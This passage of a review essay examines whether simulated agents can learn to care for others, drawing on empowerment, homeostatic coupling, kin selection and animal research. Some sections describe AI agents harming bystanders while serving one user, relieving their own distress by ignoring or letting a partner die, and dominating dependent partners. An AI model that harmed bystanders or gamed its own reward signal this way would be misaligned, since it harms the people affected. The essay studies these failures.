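An agent that comes to value another's options, by whatever route, may still not be safe for everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant whose designers had given it the aim of helping one person. The simulated world was a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and it contained the assistant, its user and a bystander the assistant was not meant to help.

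The researchers compared two assistants with different objectives. One maximised the user's empowerment, estimated as the information that the user's behaviour carried about where things would be three steps later. The other inferred the user's goal and tried to achieve it. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers counted a layout as harmful if the bystander ended up with less empowerment than it had with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

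| What the assistant could do | Harmful layouts when maximising the user's empowerment | Harmful layouts when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In the layouts with the worst harm, the assistant sometimes stood on the bystander's goal or blocked a narrow passage. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because moving the box never helped the user. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring version did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze the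 bystander because it already modelled the bystander's movements as random.

Yang and colleagues also proved that such harm must occur under certain conditions. A trade-off is an action that raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Suppose that, over a run, the assistant chooses 20 more trade-offs than a random assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1 bits. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits from these extra trade-offs. If it gains at most 1 bit from everything else the assistant does, it ends up worse off. The assistant doesn't have to be hostile to cause this harm; it only has to consistently favor the user when their interests conflict.

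The percentages measure harm relative to a random assistant, which moves boxes about and will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident. Some of the measured harm is therefore a failure to help. This matters less for the freezing and blocking, which plainly left the bystander worse off.

Giving the bystander's empowerment equal weight in the objective reduced the problem. In 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. But the user achieved significantly fewer goals. Someone also has to decide whose empowerment to include and how to weight it, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

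An agent that included one partner in its model of itself would be in much the same position as this assistant. Its concern for the partner would not make it care about strangers, and might make it more willing to push them aside.

Empowering a person can even fail to help them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant may prefer to give a person broad influence over things unrelated to their goals. Suppose a woman wants to enter one of four rooms, and an assistant can give her one of two control panels. The first has a button to open each door, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. The second switches ten lamps on and off, which gives her 10 bits because it can produce 1,024 patterns. An assistant that maximises her empowerment would give her the second panel,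 even though it opens no doors.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure based on a person's chance of reaching each goal on a list of possible goals. This measure favours the panel that opens doors, but somebody has to supply the list. In random simulated worlds, the measures they studied were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time, even though the researchers had excluded cases like the lamps.

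### Is domination short-sighted?

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that domination is often a bad strategy when agents depend on each other enough, because the dominant agent damages something it needs. This is their reply to the worry that agents will force others to serve them.

This works when forcing a partner to work is likely enough to break it down. Suppose that sharing with the partner earns an agent 3 points per step indefinitely, while forcing it to work earns 5 points per step until it breaks down, and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, sharing is worth 300 points. If the forced partner has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, forcing is worth about 251 points, so sharing is better. At a 0.5% chance, forcing is worth about 334 points and is the better choice.

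The reply therefore holds only if domination does enough damage to matter, the horizon is long, and partners are hard to replace. With a shorter horizon (γ = 0.9) and the original 1% risk, sharing is worth 30 points and forcing about 46. If an agent can immediately replace each partner that breaks down, forcing earns 5 points per step forever, which is worth 500 at γ = 0.99.

Proponents can make a better argument from vulnerability than from dependence alone. A strong agent may become weak if its body can fail. A robot whose motors are wearing out might therefore benefit from treating weaker robots fairly now, if they will be able to help it later. This works only if the weaker robots remember how it treated them and can refuse to help it. Even then, agents that will never be strong enough to help get the least protection, and an agent that can repair itself has the least reason to treat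 others fairly.

The larger difficulty is that a far-sighted agent can dominate others without destroying them. Dairy farmers and their cows have depended on each other for thousands of years. A sensible farmer feeds the herd and pays for a vet, which counts as care. The farmer also decides where the cows go, takes their calves and has cows killed when their milk yield falls. Dependence can give an agent strong reasons to keep another alive and equally strong reasons to limit what the other can do.

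## Helping others because their need registers as one's own

If a dairy farmer cares for a cow only for its milk, that care may end when the cow stops producing it. With homeostatic coupling, another agent's need would raise the helper's own homeostatic drive, so relieving that need would be rewarding even if the other agent could do nothing in return.

The rule adds one term to the drive of a single agent:

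total drive = own drive + w × partner's drive

The agent's reward is still β times any fall in its drive, but that drive now includes its partner's drive, weighted by w. At w = 0 the agent is indifferent to its partner, and at w = 1 the partner's need counts as much as its own. If w is negative, the agent is rewarded when its partner gets worse.

### One meal for two hungry agents

The earlier food example shows what the extra term does. It uses a squared-energy drive, upkeep of 0.003, meals of 0.1 and β of 100. Suppose one agent holds the only meal and has energy of −0.10, while its partner is at −0.60.

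| Holder's choice | Holder's energy after | Partner's energy after | Reward at w = 0 | Reward at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the food | −0.003 | −0.603 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Pass the food | −0.103 | −0.503 | −0.06 | +5.3 |

Passing leaves the holder's drive 0.0106 higher than eating would, and the partner's 0.1106 lower. Passing is therefore better when w × 0.1106 exceeds 0.0106, which means w must be above about 0.096. Such weak coupling is enough because squaring makes slight hunger count for little and severe hunger count for a lot.

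The switching point depends on the needs of both agents. If the holder is at −0.40 and the partner is at −0.60, the holder's w has to exceed about 0.64 before it gives the food away, so a holder with w at 0.5 eats the food even though its partner is hungrier. If both are at −0.60, the switching point is exactly 1. A coupled agent with w below 1 therefore still puts itself first when needs are equal, and it helps most readily when its own need is low.

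### Helping with and without coupling

Yoshida and Man tested coupling in three simulated worlds, first in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* and then in their longer 2025 study. The simplest world imitates an experiment in which brown capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. An agent with high energy that gets no food has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

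Yoshida and Man trained the holder under four conditions. In the first, its drive covered only its own energy, and it could observe only its own energy. In the second, it could also observe its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. In the third, which they call affective empathy, its drive included its partner's drive, with w at 0.5, but it could not observe its partner's energy. In the fourth, its drive included its partner's drive and it could observe its partner's energy.

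Over 20 training runs per condition, only the coupled holders kept both agents alive for long. Observation alone made no difference, and could hardly have made any in this world, because an agent that considers only its own energy always does best by eating, whatever it knows about its partner. A holder with high energy that passes has a 10% risk of dropping to low. For a coupled holder that looks one step ahead, the certain recovery of a partner with low energy outweighs that risk once w exceeds 0.1.

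In the other two worlds, helping took more than a single choice. In the grid, the holder had to fetch food from one end of a line of five cells and carry it to a partner stuck at the other end. In the field, both agents could move and find food, but each had a 0.05% chance per step of an accident that cut its energy to −0.7 and left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Yoshida and Man show a coupled agent collecting food, returning to its immobile partner and feeding it so that it could move again. Uncoupled agents did not learn to help in either world, whether or not they could see their partner's energy.

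The field tests the argument from dependence, because either agent might later need the other to rescue it. Dependence did not produce care there, but the test was weak. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a future accident counted for roughly 5% as much as an immediate one, so the agents had little reason to plan for a rescue they might need later.

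### Learning to read a partner's need

In these first experiments, the simulation gave the holder its partner's exact energy, which no animal can know about another. Yoshida and Man's 2025 study replaced this value with an outward expression, five numbers that serve as a face. Both agents used the same fixed network to convert their energy into an expression.

The holder had access to its own energy and expression, so it could train a second network, the decoder, to infer its energy from its expression. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expression and used the estimated energy as the partner's term in the drive. In some conditions the holder also received the raw expression or the decoded energy as an observation. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the grid.

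| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only, raw expression | 356 | 368 |
| Observation only, decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and raw expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupling and decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

With observation only, the pair survived for about 333 steps, which is how long an agent lasts without food, as expected if the partner got almost nothing. With coupling and a trained decoder, the pair lasted six to eight times as long.

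This is the best evidence that a vulnerable body can contribute to care. The holder could interpret another's hunger because it had been hungry itself and had shown it in the same way. But the method works only if the two bodies are alike, because a partner whose expressions meant something else would mislead the decoder. A holder that had always eaten well would also have few examples of severe hunger to learn from.

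The results for untrained decoders are harder to explain. A decoder with random weights should give the holder no reliable information, yet pairs with such decoders survived for well over 1,000 steps on average. These averages are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±800 steps. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and did not see it in the simplest world. They suggest that the grid's continuous energy levels may be involved, but leave the question open.

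One possible explanation is that networks of the type used tend to give larger outputs for larger inputs, even with random weights. An untrained decoder might therefore produce a number that grew as the partner got hungrier, though on the wrong scale. The holder's coupling would then have the right direction but a random strength, so some holders would help and others would not. Whatever the explanation, untrained decoders helped only in the coupled conditions.

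### A controller that can be taken apart

A trained network is hard to inspect, so it is difficult to confirm why a coupled agent helps. For the single-author preprint *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) built a much simpler agent by hand, with a controller that does not learn. The controller predicts the results of possible actions and scores them by their effect on the agent's own internal variables, including its estimate of its energy and a stand-in for good and bad feeling. The strength of the coupling, λ, plays the same part as w.

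In a one-step world, the agent holding the food started with energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The holder ate the food when λ was below about 0.91 and passed it when λ was higher. With λ at 0.95, the holder finished at 0.54 and its partner at 0.44. Without coupling, they finished at 0.79 and 0.19, so the holder ended with 0.25 less energy when it helped.

In a longer task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to its partner at the other end. Without coupling, the agent ate the food, and its partner finished with an energy of 0.02. With coupling, the agent delivered the food on the ninth step, and its partner finished at 0.27. The tasks contain no randomness, so the settings fully determine each result and repeated runs add no evidence.

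The agent stopped helping in both tasks when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it an incorrect signal of the partner's energy. A sham intervention that left the signal intact changed nothing. The helping therefore depended on information about the partner's need, and adding an extra number to the agent's drive was not enough to produce it.

The comparison with observation alone is less informative here than in Yoshida and Man's experiments. When λ is zero, information about the partner cannot affect this controller's choices, so observation alone was bound to fail. Sanyal accepts this and limits the negative result to this architecture.

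Coupling also failed when the metabolic load rose. Under a low load, the corridor agent helped at every tested λ from 0.25 to 1, but under medium and high loads it did not help at any tested strength. Because the load settings changed the energy used for upkeep, the energy used for moving and the value of food together, the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Still, the result suggests that coupling may be unreliable in an emergency, when both agents are likely to be short of energy and time.

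The coupling strength at which helping begins varies widely, from about 0.096 in the worked example to 0.91 in Sanyal's one-step world. A designer could not assume that a value that produces help in one setting would do so in another.

### Is coupling a reward for helping?

Under Yoshida and Man's rule, we can separate the reward into two parts:

reward = β × fall in own drive + w × β × fall in partner's drive

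The second part is w times the reward that the partner would earn from its own homeostasis. Other researchers have used this arrangement openly as a change to the reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent

utility = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

and described the method as an extension of reward shaping. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. A coupling of w = 0.5 is equivalent to α = 1/3.

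*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* describes a coupling term in the individual's reward function and concludes that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

Sanyal disagrees in the case of the hand-built controller. The partner's distress changes that agent's internal state, and the agent's ordinary self-regulation then produces the helping, without a separate term for the partner's welfare. Sanyal thinks the interventions support this explanation because cutting the coupling ended the helping and left the planner unchanged.

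Neither point is decisive. If a designer had added an explicit bonus for the partner's welfare, removing it would also have ended the helping and left the planner unchanged. The partner's distress also enters the controller's score, which penalises "body-budget error" among other quantities. Sanyal implements this error as the agent's own distress plus λ times its partner's. At λ = 0.95, an action loses 0.38 points for each unit of distress the partner is expected to suffer, apart from any effect on the agent's other variables.

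A better reason to treat coupling as different is that a coupled agent has to find out for itself what relieves its partner, whereas a designer who rewards an agent for passing food has already chosen the behaviour. Under the same kind of drive, the coupled agent learned to fetch, carry and pass in the grid and to rescue in the field. The researchers wrote the partner's welfare into the reward but not these behaviours, so coupling avoids explicit reward design only in the task-free sense.

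The care can still be non-instrumental. In Sanyal's tasks the partner was passive and its death did not end the helper's episode, so the helper had nothing to gain from keeping it useful. Likewise, a coupled robot would have a reason to protect both of its partner's arms, even if only the left one opens doors, as long as damage to either arm raised the partner's drive.

### Where the coupling comes from

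In the later version of their proposal, Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's 2024 result as the evidence most directly relevant to their account of care. They describe motivation that comes from sharing another's distress as "intrinsic rather than externally imposed". The result supports one part of their account, that helping can follow once another's need has become part of an agent's own regulation. But they also want to show how another's need becomes part of an embodied agent's regulation, and Yoshida and Man built this in by setting w to 0.5.

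The uncoupled agents match the emergence claim more closely. They had needs, they could run out of energy, and the episode ended for both agents if either one failed, but they still did not help. On its face, the experiment is evidence that vulnerability and a shared fate are not enough to produce helping.

Learning the decoder doesn't close this gap, because the holder learned to estimate its partner's need but the researchers fixed the weight on that estimate. When the holder only observed that need, it left its partner to starve even with a trained decoder.

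*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that responding to others' emotions as if they were one's own arises by default from how mammalian brains work, and did not have to evolve for its social benefits. An animal learns which situations are good or bad for it. Because another animal's pain resembles its own, what it has learned about pain may extend to the other animal.

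*Against empathy-by-default* replies that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains routinely attach quite different feelings to situations that share some features. *Social drives 1*, a 2025 essay on the human sense of sympathy, adds that accidental sympathy might not last, because a learned desire persists only if it keeps predicting reward. An agent that mistakes its partner's hunger for its own and gives away its meal gets hungrier, and over time it learns to tell the two cases apart.

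The reply is more convincing for an agent that keeps learning. An accidental sympathy could survive if learning stopped early, much as the newborn agents' attachments did, or if the confusion affected the reward itself as well as the agent's prediction of it. *Social drives 1* proposes that human brains work in the second way, so that merely believing a distant friend is suffering produces a real negative reward. On that account, though, sympathy still starts from an innate circuit. Yoshida and Man's observation-only agents showed no lasting sympathy by default, but they received their partner's energy through a separate input, which made it easy to distinguish from their own.

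Coupling may also benefit the agent that has it, in which case selection could favour it. In a stag hunt, for example, two agents each choose whether to hunt or forage, and the hunt succeeds only if both join. Hunting together earns each agent 2 points, foraging earns 1, and hunting alone loses 2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will. With w at 0.5, that threshold falls to 50%. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making one agent in a pair prosocial was almost as effective as making both prosocial, and could raise that agent's own payoff. But when the least committed of five players determined the result, even making many of them prosocial sometimes didn't help.

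Some researchers would prefer to build empathy into AI deliberately. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that existing work on artificial empathy focuses on recognising emotions and performing the right response, and that leaving out feeling encourages sociopathic behaviour. They conclude that AI must be both vulnerable and fully empathic to prevent this. USC Dornsife, the college where Damasio works, adds in its account of the argument that AI lacks the fear of pain and death that restrains even human sociopaths.

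The coupling experiments support the first half of this argument, because agents that could read a partner's need but had no stake in it did nothing. They don't show that the helper has to be vulnerable. If we remove the holder's own drive from the worked example and keep its partner's, the holder passes the food even more readily. The holder's own vulnerability helped it learn to read its partner, but the need it relieved came from the partner's vulnerability.

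### Agents with little reason to stay alive

The failure of the uncoupled agents may be weaker evidence about vulnerability than it first appears, because their reward gave them little reason to stay alive. Yoshida and Man rewarded only reductions in the drive and describe no separate penalty for the end of an episode.

In the grid, an uncoupled holder at −0.10 has a drive of only 0.01, so it can earn at most 1 more point, however long it lives. It therefore loses almost nothing if its partner starves and the episode ends. At its set point it loses nothing, like the homeostatic agent beside the predator.

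Suppose the holder also earned 1 point for every step it survived. Its partner is at −0.70 and will starve in 100 steps, which would end the episode for both. One meal postpones this by about 33 steps. With γ at 0.99, the extra steps are worth about 10 points to the holder now, compared with 1 point for eating the meal. The holder should therefore feed its partner even without any coupling, after allowing for the time it takes to carry food along the grid.

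Yoshida and Man do not report whether an uncoupled agent that values continued existence would help a partner whose death ends the agent's own life. An agent following the maximum occupancy principle would have a similar reason to help, because it loses its whole future when the episode ends. This question matters for Christov-Moore and colleagues, whose agents are supposed to avoid terminal states above all.

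However, a positive result would be evidence for the route through dependence, and the care would be instrumental. The designers also imposed an unusually strong form of dependence by ending the episode for both agents when either one dies. Sanyal removed this rule so that the agent could have no hidden reason to help. Without the rule, a holder that fed its partner only to stay alive would stop feeding it.

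### How coupled care can fail

Coupling motivates an agent to reduce its partner's need, but doesn't ensure that it can detect that need. In Yoshida and Man's simplest world, holders with coupling but no view of their partner's energy passed food very often, which kept the partner's energy high but gave it many unnecessary meals. In the grid, they fed their partner at widely varying levels of its energy. Holders that could also observe their partner's energy gave food more selectively. Feeding without this information is a more serious fault in the grid, because an agent there dies if its energy rises above 1.

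A coupled agent that does look responds to signs of need, which may be false. In the worked example, suppose both agents are really at −0.10 but the partner shows the expression of an agent at −0.60. At w = 0.5 the holder gives up its meal, although on the true figures it should have eaten. *Social drives 1* similarly notes that people who care how others feel give them an incentive to exaggerate their feelings. If a partner hides its hunger, or its body doesn't show it, the agent may fail to help when the need is real.

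Even an accurate signal can lead to the wrong kind of help. *Social drives 1* points out that people tend to assume others like what they like. A decoder trained on one's own body has the same assumption built in. Sympathy can also favour immediate relief over lasting benefit.

The most troubling failure is that an agent can relieve its own distress without helping. Return to the partner at −0.60, and suppose the holder treats a partner it cannot see as having no need. With w at 0.5, turning away removes the partner's whole contribution to the drive at once:

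| Holder's choice at w = 0.5 | Reward at that step |
|---|---|
| Eat the food | +0.8 |
| Pass the food | +5.3 |
| Turn away from the partner | +17.9 |

If the holder looks back, the distress returns and cancels the gain, so the holder has a reason to keep looking away. Letting the partner die would bring the same relief if a dead partner's need no longer counted. Yoshida and Man's agents could not escape the distress in either of these ways, because the simulation always supplied the signal and the episode ended when an agent died. Their success therefore doesn't show that coupled agents would help if they could avoid seeing their partner's need.

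*Social drives 1* describes several ways people can do so. They can think about something else, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, decide that the sufferer is unimportant, or persuade themselves that nothing is wrong. They can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, whose pain then becomes pleasant to them. This changes the sign of w in the formula, and having a vulnerable body does not determine that sign.

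A designer could make the simplest escape, looking away, useless by having the agent remember its partner's last known need and assume that it grows with time. But an agent able to influence its own beliefs would still gain by concluding that somebody else had fed the partner. *Social drives 1* attributes much of people's willingness to face suffering to other motives, such as wanting to be admired for their compassion, attention they cannot easily control, and love. If that is right, coupling alone explains less of human care than the experiments with captive partners suggest.

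## How selection produces care for offspring

In the coupling experiments, researchers decided how much a partner's need should count. Mice and birds feed their young without anyone having made that decision for them, even though it leaves them considerably worse off. Selection can explain this without any reward signal. An inherited tendency to feed one's young spreads if animals with it leave more descendants than animals without it, even if it doesn't benefit the parents themselves.

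### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours costly helping:

relatedness × benefit > cost

The cost is the number of offspring the helper loses, on average, by helping, and the benefit is the average number the recipient gains. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the same inherited tendency than a random member of the population. Kin selection is the evolution of helping through its benefits to relatives.

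Suppose that giving away a meal costs the helper 0.2 offspring and gains the recipient 0.5.

| Recipient | Relatedness | Relatedness × benefit | Cost | Does the tendency spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Child of two parents | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Niece or nephew | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.2 | No |
| Unrelated animal | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | No |

The rule looks like the condition for helping a useful partner, with relatedness in place of the probability of a return. But the helper needn't get anything back, because the benefit goes to other carriers of the tendency. Kin selection can therefore produce non-instrumental care, such as feeding a child that will never repay its parent. A meal does most for a child that can't find its own, so kin selection can also favour helping the helpless, whom a self-interested agent has the least reason to help. However, selection does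 not favour feeding a child that is too ill for food to save, because the benefit is zero.

The rule is hard to test in the wild because biologists can rarely measure costs and benefits in numbers of offspring. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used long-term data on a small bird whose helpers feed chicks that are not their own. They found that helping made the helpers less likely to survive, which is a cost under the rule. In a simulation, researchers can control the conditions and follow every individual.

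### Parents and infants in a simulated world

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated a world of 100 by 100 cells that started with 2,000 agents and could hold up to 2,500. Each starting agent had a neural network with random settings that stayed fixed for life. Offspring received a copy of their single parent's network with small random changes. The simulation had no reward, fitness function or reset.

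Agents ate plants, each of which provided 20 units of energy. They lost 0.1 units per step, plus 1 unit whenever they acted. An agent with at least 85 units could reproduce, which used 30 units. Its child started with 65 units and could not reproduce for its first 100 steps. An infant that acted at every step and found no food would die after about 60 steps.

An agent could also give one plant's worth of energy to a neighbour it was facing. Three gifts used about as much of a parent's energy as two births, so feeding a child left less energy for having more children. Because children were near-copies of their parents, relatedness was close to 1, and Hamilton's rule predicts that feeding them should spread whenever it increases the child's reproduction by more than it reduces the parent's. With two parents, the gain would have to be more than twice the loss, so this world was unusually favourable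 to care.

To vary the benefit, the researchers made life harder only for infants. In different sets of runs, infants gained less energy from each plant, failed more often when they tried to eat, or failed more often when they tried to move. The researchers ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 steps. They estimated the benefit by comparing the lifespans of infants that received food from another agent with those of infants that did not.

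Parents evolved to feed their infants even though this left them worse off, and they did so more where food from others added more to an infant's life. Their feeding also became more selective. Selectivity is the share of feedings that went to the feeder's own offspring, minus the share expected if agents fed whoever they faced. For example, if 60% of feedings went to offspring but offspring made up 40% of the agents a feeder faced, selectivity was 0.2.

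The effects were clear but modest. The table shows the share of variation between runs that the estimated benefit explained, with both measures on a logarithmic scale.

| What made infancy harder | Variation in feeding explained | Variation in selectivity explained |
|---|---|---|
| Less energy from each plant | 31% | 14% |
| More failed attempts to eat | 14% | 4% |
| More failed attempts to move | 30% | 25% |
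| All runs combined | 25% | 12% |

About three-quarters of the variation in feeding therefore had other causes, which may include chance mutations. The comparison also probably exaggerates how much food helped, because an infant that lives longer for any reason has more time to receive food. A stronger sign of kin selection is that selectivity explained 71% of the variation in the amount of feeding. Agents fed others a lot mainly in runs where they directed the food to their own young.

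#### Why birthplace mattered more than recognition

Taylor-Davies and colleagues then tested how parents managed to feed the right infants. In one set of runs, agents could no longer recognise their own infants but could still tell infants from adults. In another, they could recognise their offspring, but each child was born in a random place instead of beside its parent. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of food and how much and how selectively agents fed infants, but random birthplaces weakened it considerably more.

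When children are born beside their parents, a parent that can't recognise its child can still feed the infant next to it, which is usually its own. Being able to recognise the child rarely helps if it is born elsewhere. Agents saw only an 11-by-11 area around themselves, so a child placed at random had about a 1.2% chance of starting within its parent's view. Even then, the parent had to reach the child before feeding it.

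#### What the designers supplied

The designers supplied an action for feeding others, a marker for infants and another for an agent's own offspring. They also chose to start children beside their parents and to make infancy difficult. Selection could not have produced feeding without the feed action, which Bejjani and colleagues' agents lacked.

But the designers didn't supply any tendency to use the feed action, or any score for using it well. This makes the simulation the best example so far of care without explicit reward design, in the selection-only sense. The care doesn't depend on open-ended evolution, since feeding can spread through a population in which no other new behavior evolves.

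The result also changes the role of vulnerability in the argument. Food helped the infant more because it was vulnerable, but giving food away was riskier for a parent that was vulnerable too. A world that is hard for everyone could therefore produce less care than one that is hard only for the young.

### Changing relatedness in robots

The feeding simulation tested only part of Hamilton's rule because relatedness hardly varied in it. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) varied relatedness directly by putting different proportions of clones into groups of eight simulated robots. The robots pushed food items to a white wall. A network with 33 inherited connection strengths controlled each robot's wheels and determined whether the robot kept the credit for an item or shared it among the other seven.

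The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they ran 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than this ratio, and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither choice, and the average share of items that robots gave away stayed close to its starting level of one half.

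Hamilton's original derivation assumed that inherited changes have small effects. In these robots, a single mutation often changed performance by more than a quarter, but Hamilton's rule still predicted when sharing would evolve.

The robot test provides weaker evidence about care without designed rewards than the feeding simulation does. The experimenters calculated a fitness score from the food credited to each robot and used it to choose whose genes to copy. The score never rewarded a robot for sharing, so the design was self-regarding, but it wasn't selection-only. The robots also exchanged credit towards reproduction, and none would have starved without it.

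*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast between clones and strangers, with ten simulations of each pairing. The robots had no memory of past encounters. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often. Robots paired with unrelated partners helped less than they would have by chance, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

### When selection shapes the reward

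Selection can also act through what animals find rewarding. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated this process with prey and predators that inherited the weights in their reward functions. The weights set how rewarding it was to eat, move, see prey and see predators. Newborns inherited no behaviour, so each had to use these rewards to learn how to act.

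The weights began near zero. After nearly 500 generations of prey, the weight on seeing other prey had become positive in most runs, so prey found company rewarding. Nobody had chosen this value, so the study shows that selection can produce part of a reward function, in this case a social drive.

Selection can also make the reward weight for company negative, so that agents find company unpleasant. This happened in more prey when food was scarce, while the weight rose when predators could catch prey more easily. In a world with dangerous pits instead of predators, agents consistently evolved to dislike company. All these agents could die, but how they evolved to feel about company depended on what was likely to kill them. They could not feed or rescue each other, so the study is about the evolution of sociability, which is only a possible first step towards care.

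Other recent work builds in more of the result by design. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) adds other agents' rewards to an agent's own, weighted by how similar their genes are. If two agents share three of four genes, each counts the other's reward at 0.75, so an agent gains by giving up 1 point to give the other 2. This is the coupling rule again, with genetic similarity as the weight. The agents are therefore directly rewarded for helping relatives, a behavior that kin selection would otherwise have to produce.

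*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models control the agents. Newborns are so weak that they typically need food from a parent to survive. The researchers assign each agent a moral type at the start, so the simulation can show which types last but not how a disposition to care first arises. Language models have also learned from human writing, which contains many examples of parents feeding children, so the agents' care may partly reflect that writing.

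### How care reaches beyond kin

The feeding simulation suggests one way care can extend to strangers. Feeding any nearby infant works well when nearby infants are usually one's own, and it does not require recognising relatives. But a carer that does this will also feed unrelated infants nearby. Many small birds feed a cuckoo chick in their nest for this reason. Selection favours rules that worked well on average in the past, even if they fail in some cases.

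In their introduction to Dædalus' *The Social Science of Caregiving* (2025), Alison Gopnik, Margaret Levi and Zachary Ugolnik treat care for offspring as the basic biological case, from which human care extends to the old, the ill, distant strangers and even the dead. They argue that carers give resources to others who lack them, and do so because of that lack, regardless of what they get in return. This distinguishes care from trade and from power, in which the weaker party serves the stronger, as a cow serves a farmer.

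Care often follows attachments, which are lasting emotional bonds between particular individuals, such as a parent and a child. Rigney (2024), in *A fine line between attack and care*, notes that the hormone oxytocin helps establish both a mother's bond with her infant and the bond between romantic partners. Partners are usually not relatives, so a system that supports parental care can also support care for non-relatives.

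#### Inherited motivation in mice

Research on mice suggests that animals inherit much of the motivation to care. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* identifies the medial preoptic area, near the base of the brain, as a hub for parenting. This region combines the smell, sound and touch of pups with hormonal signals, and it exchanges signals with regions that make actions rewarding. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons there that affect how adults treat pups. According to Scientific American, virgin male mice normally attack and kill pups, but they groomed them when researchers activated these neurons.

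The timing of care also points to an inherited system. *Overnight circuit remodelling drives juvenile alloparental care* found that young mice abruptly start looking after others' pups between the 14th and 15th day after birth, regardless of social experience. That is also when neurons in the same region begin to respond specifically to pups. If each mouse had to learn that caring was worthwhile, we would expect the starting age to vary with experience.

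The medial preoptic area also affects how mice treat distressed adults. A 2026 study by Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues (abstract in Neuroscience News) found that mice that did more parenting also groomed stressed adults more. Raising or lowering activity in this region changed how much they groomed. According to UCLA Health, Hong concludes that the circuits for raising young also drive comforting behaviour between adults.

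The mouse study fits the hypothesis that concern for adults grew out of care for helpless young. But it shows only that present-day mice use shared circuits for both, not which use came first. It also doesn't settle whether human kindness to strangers was an accident of evolution, which researchers dispute.

#### From shared distress to help

Under homeostatic coupling, a distressed helper can get relief by turning away. Inherited circuits may also address this weakness. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mice that came to share the stress of a cagemate in pain groomed it and licked its injury. The hormone vasopressin activated neurons that connect this shared stress to a region involved in reward. Helping was therefore rewarding in itself, which gave the mouse a reason to approach. *A vasopressin gate transforms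 social distress into caregiving* adds that levels of a stress hormone fell in both animals.

The mice were helping familiar companions, so the result may not apply to strangers. Their motives are also uncertain. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* that other researchers have questioned whether rodents help for the other animal's sake or to relieve their own alarm. The motive matters less if care means behaviour, but a rodent that helps to calm itself might stop helping if it had an easier way to calm down.

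An animal that has the circuits for care may still not provide it. Rigney describes a study of virgin voles in which the same oxytocin pathways regulated both care for pups and attacks on them. Another report in Neuroscience News describes some male African striped mice that groom pups and keep them warm, and others that ignore or attack them.

Ants provide the best biological support for connecting care with self-maintenance. Daniel Kronauer, whose laboratory studies how ants switch between caring for young and foraging, says in Rockefeller University's *Researchers uncover clues to how parenting behavior evolved in ants* that parental behaviour builds on the circuitry for feeding. An animal's system for meeting its own needs can therefore become part of a system for meeting another's. Selection had many generations to make this change, so it doesn't imply that an individual ant comes to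 care for young by understanding its own hunger.

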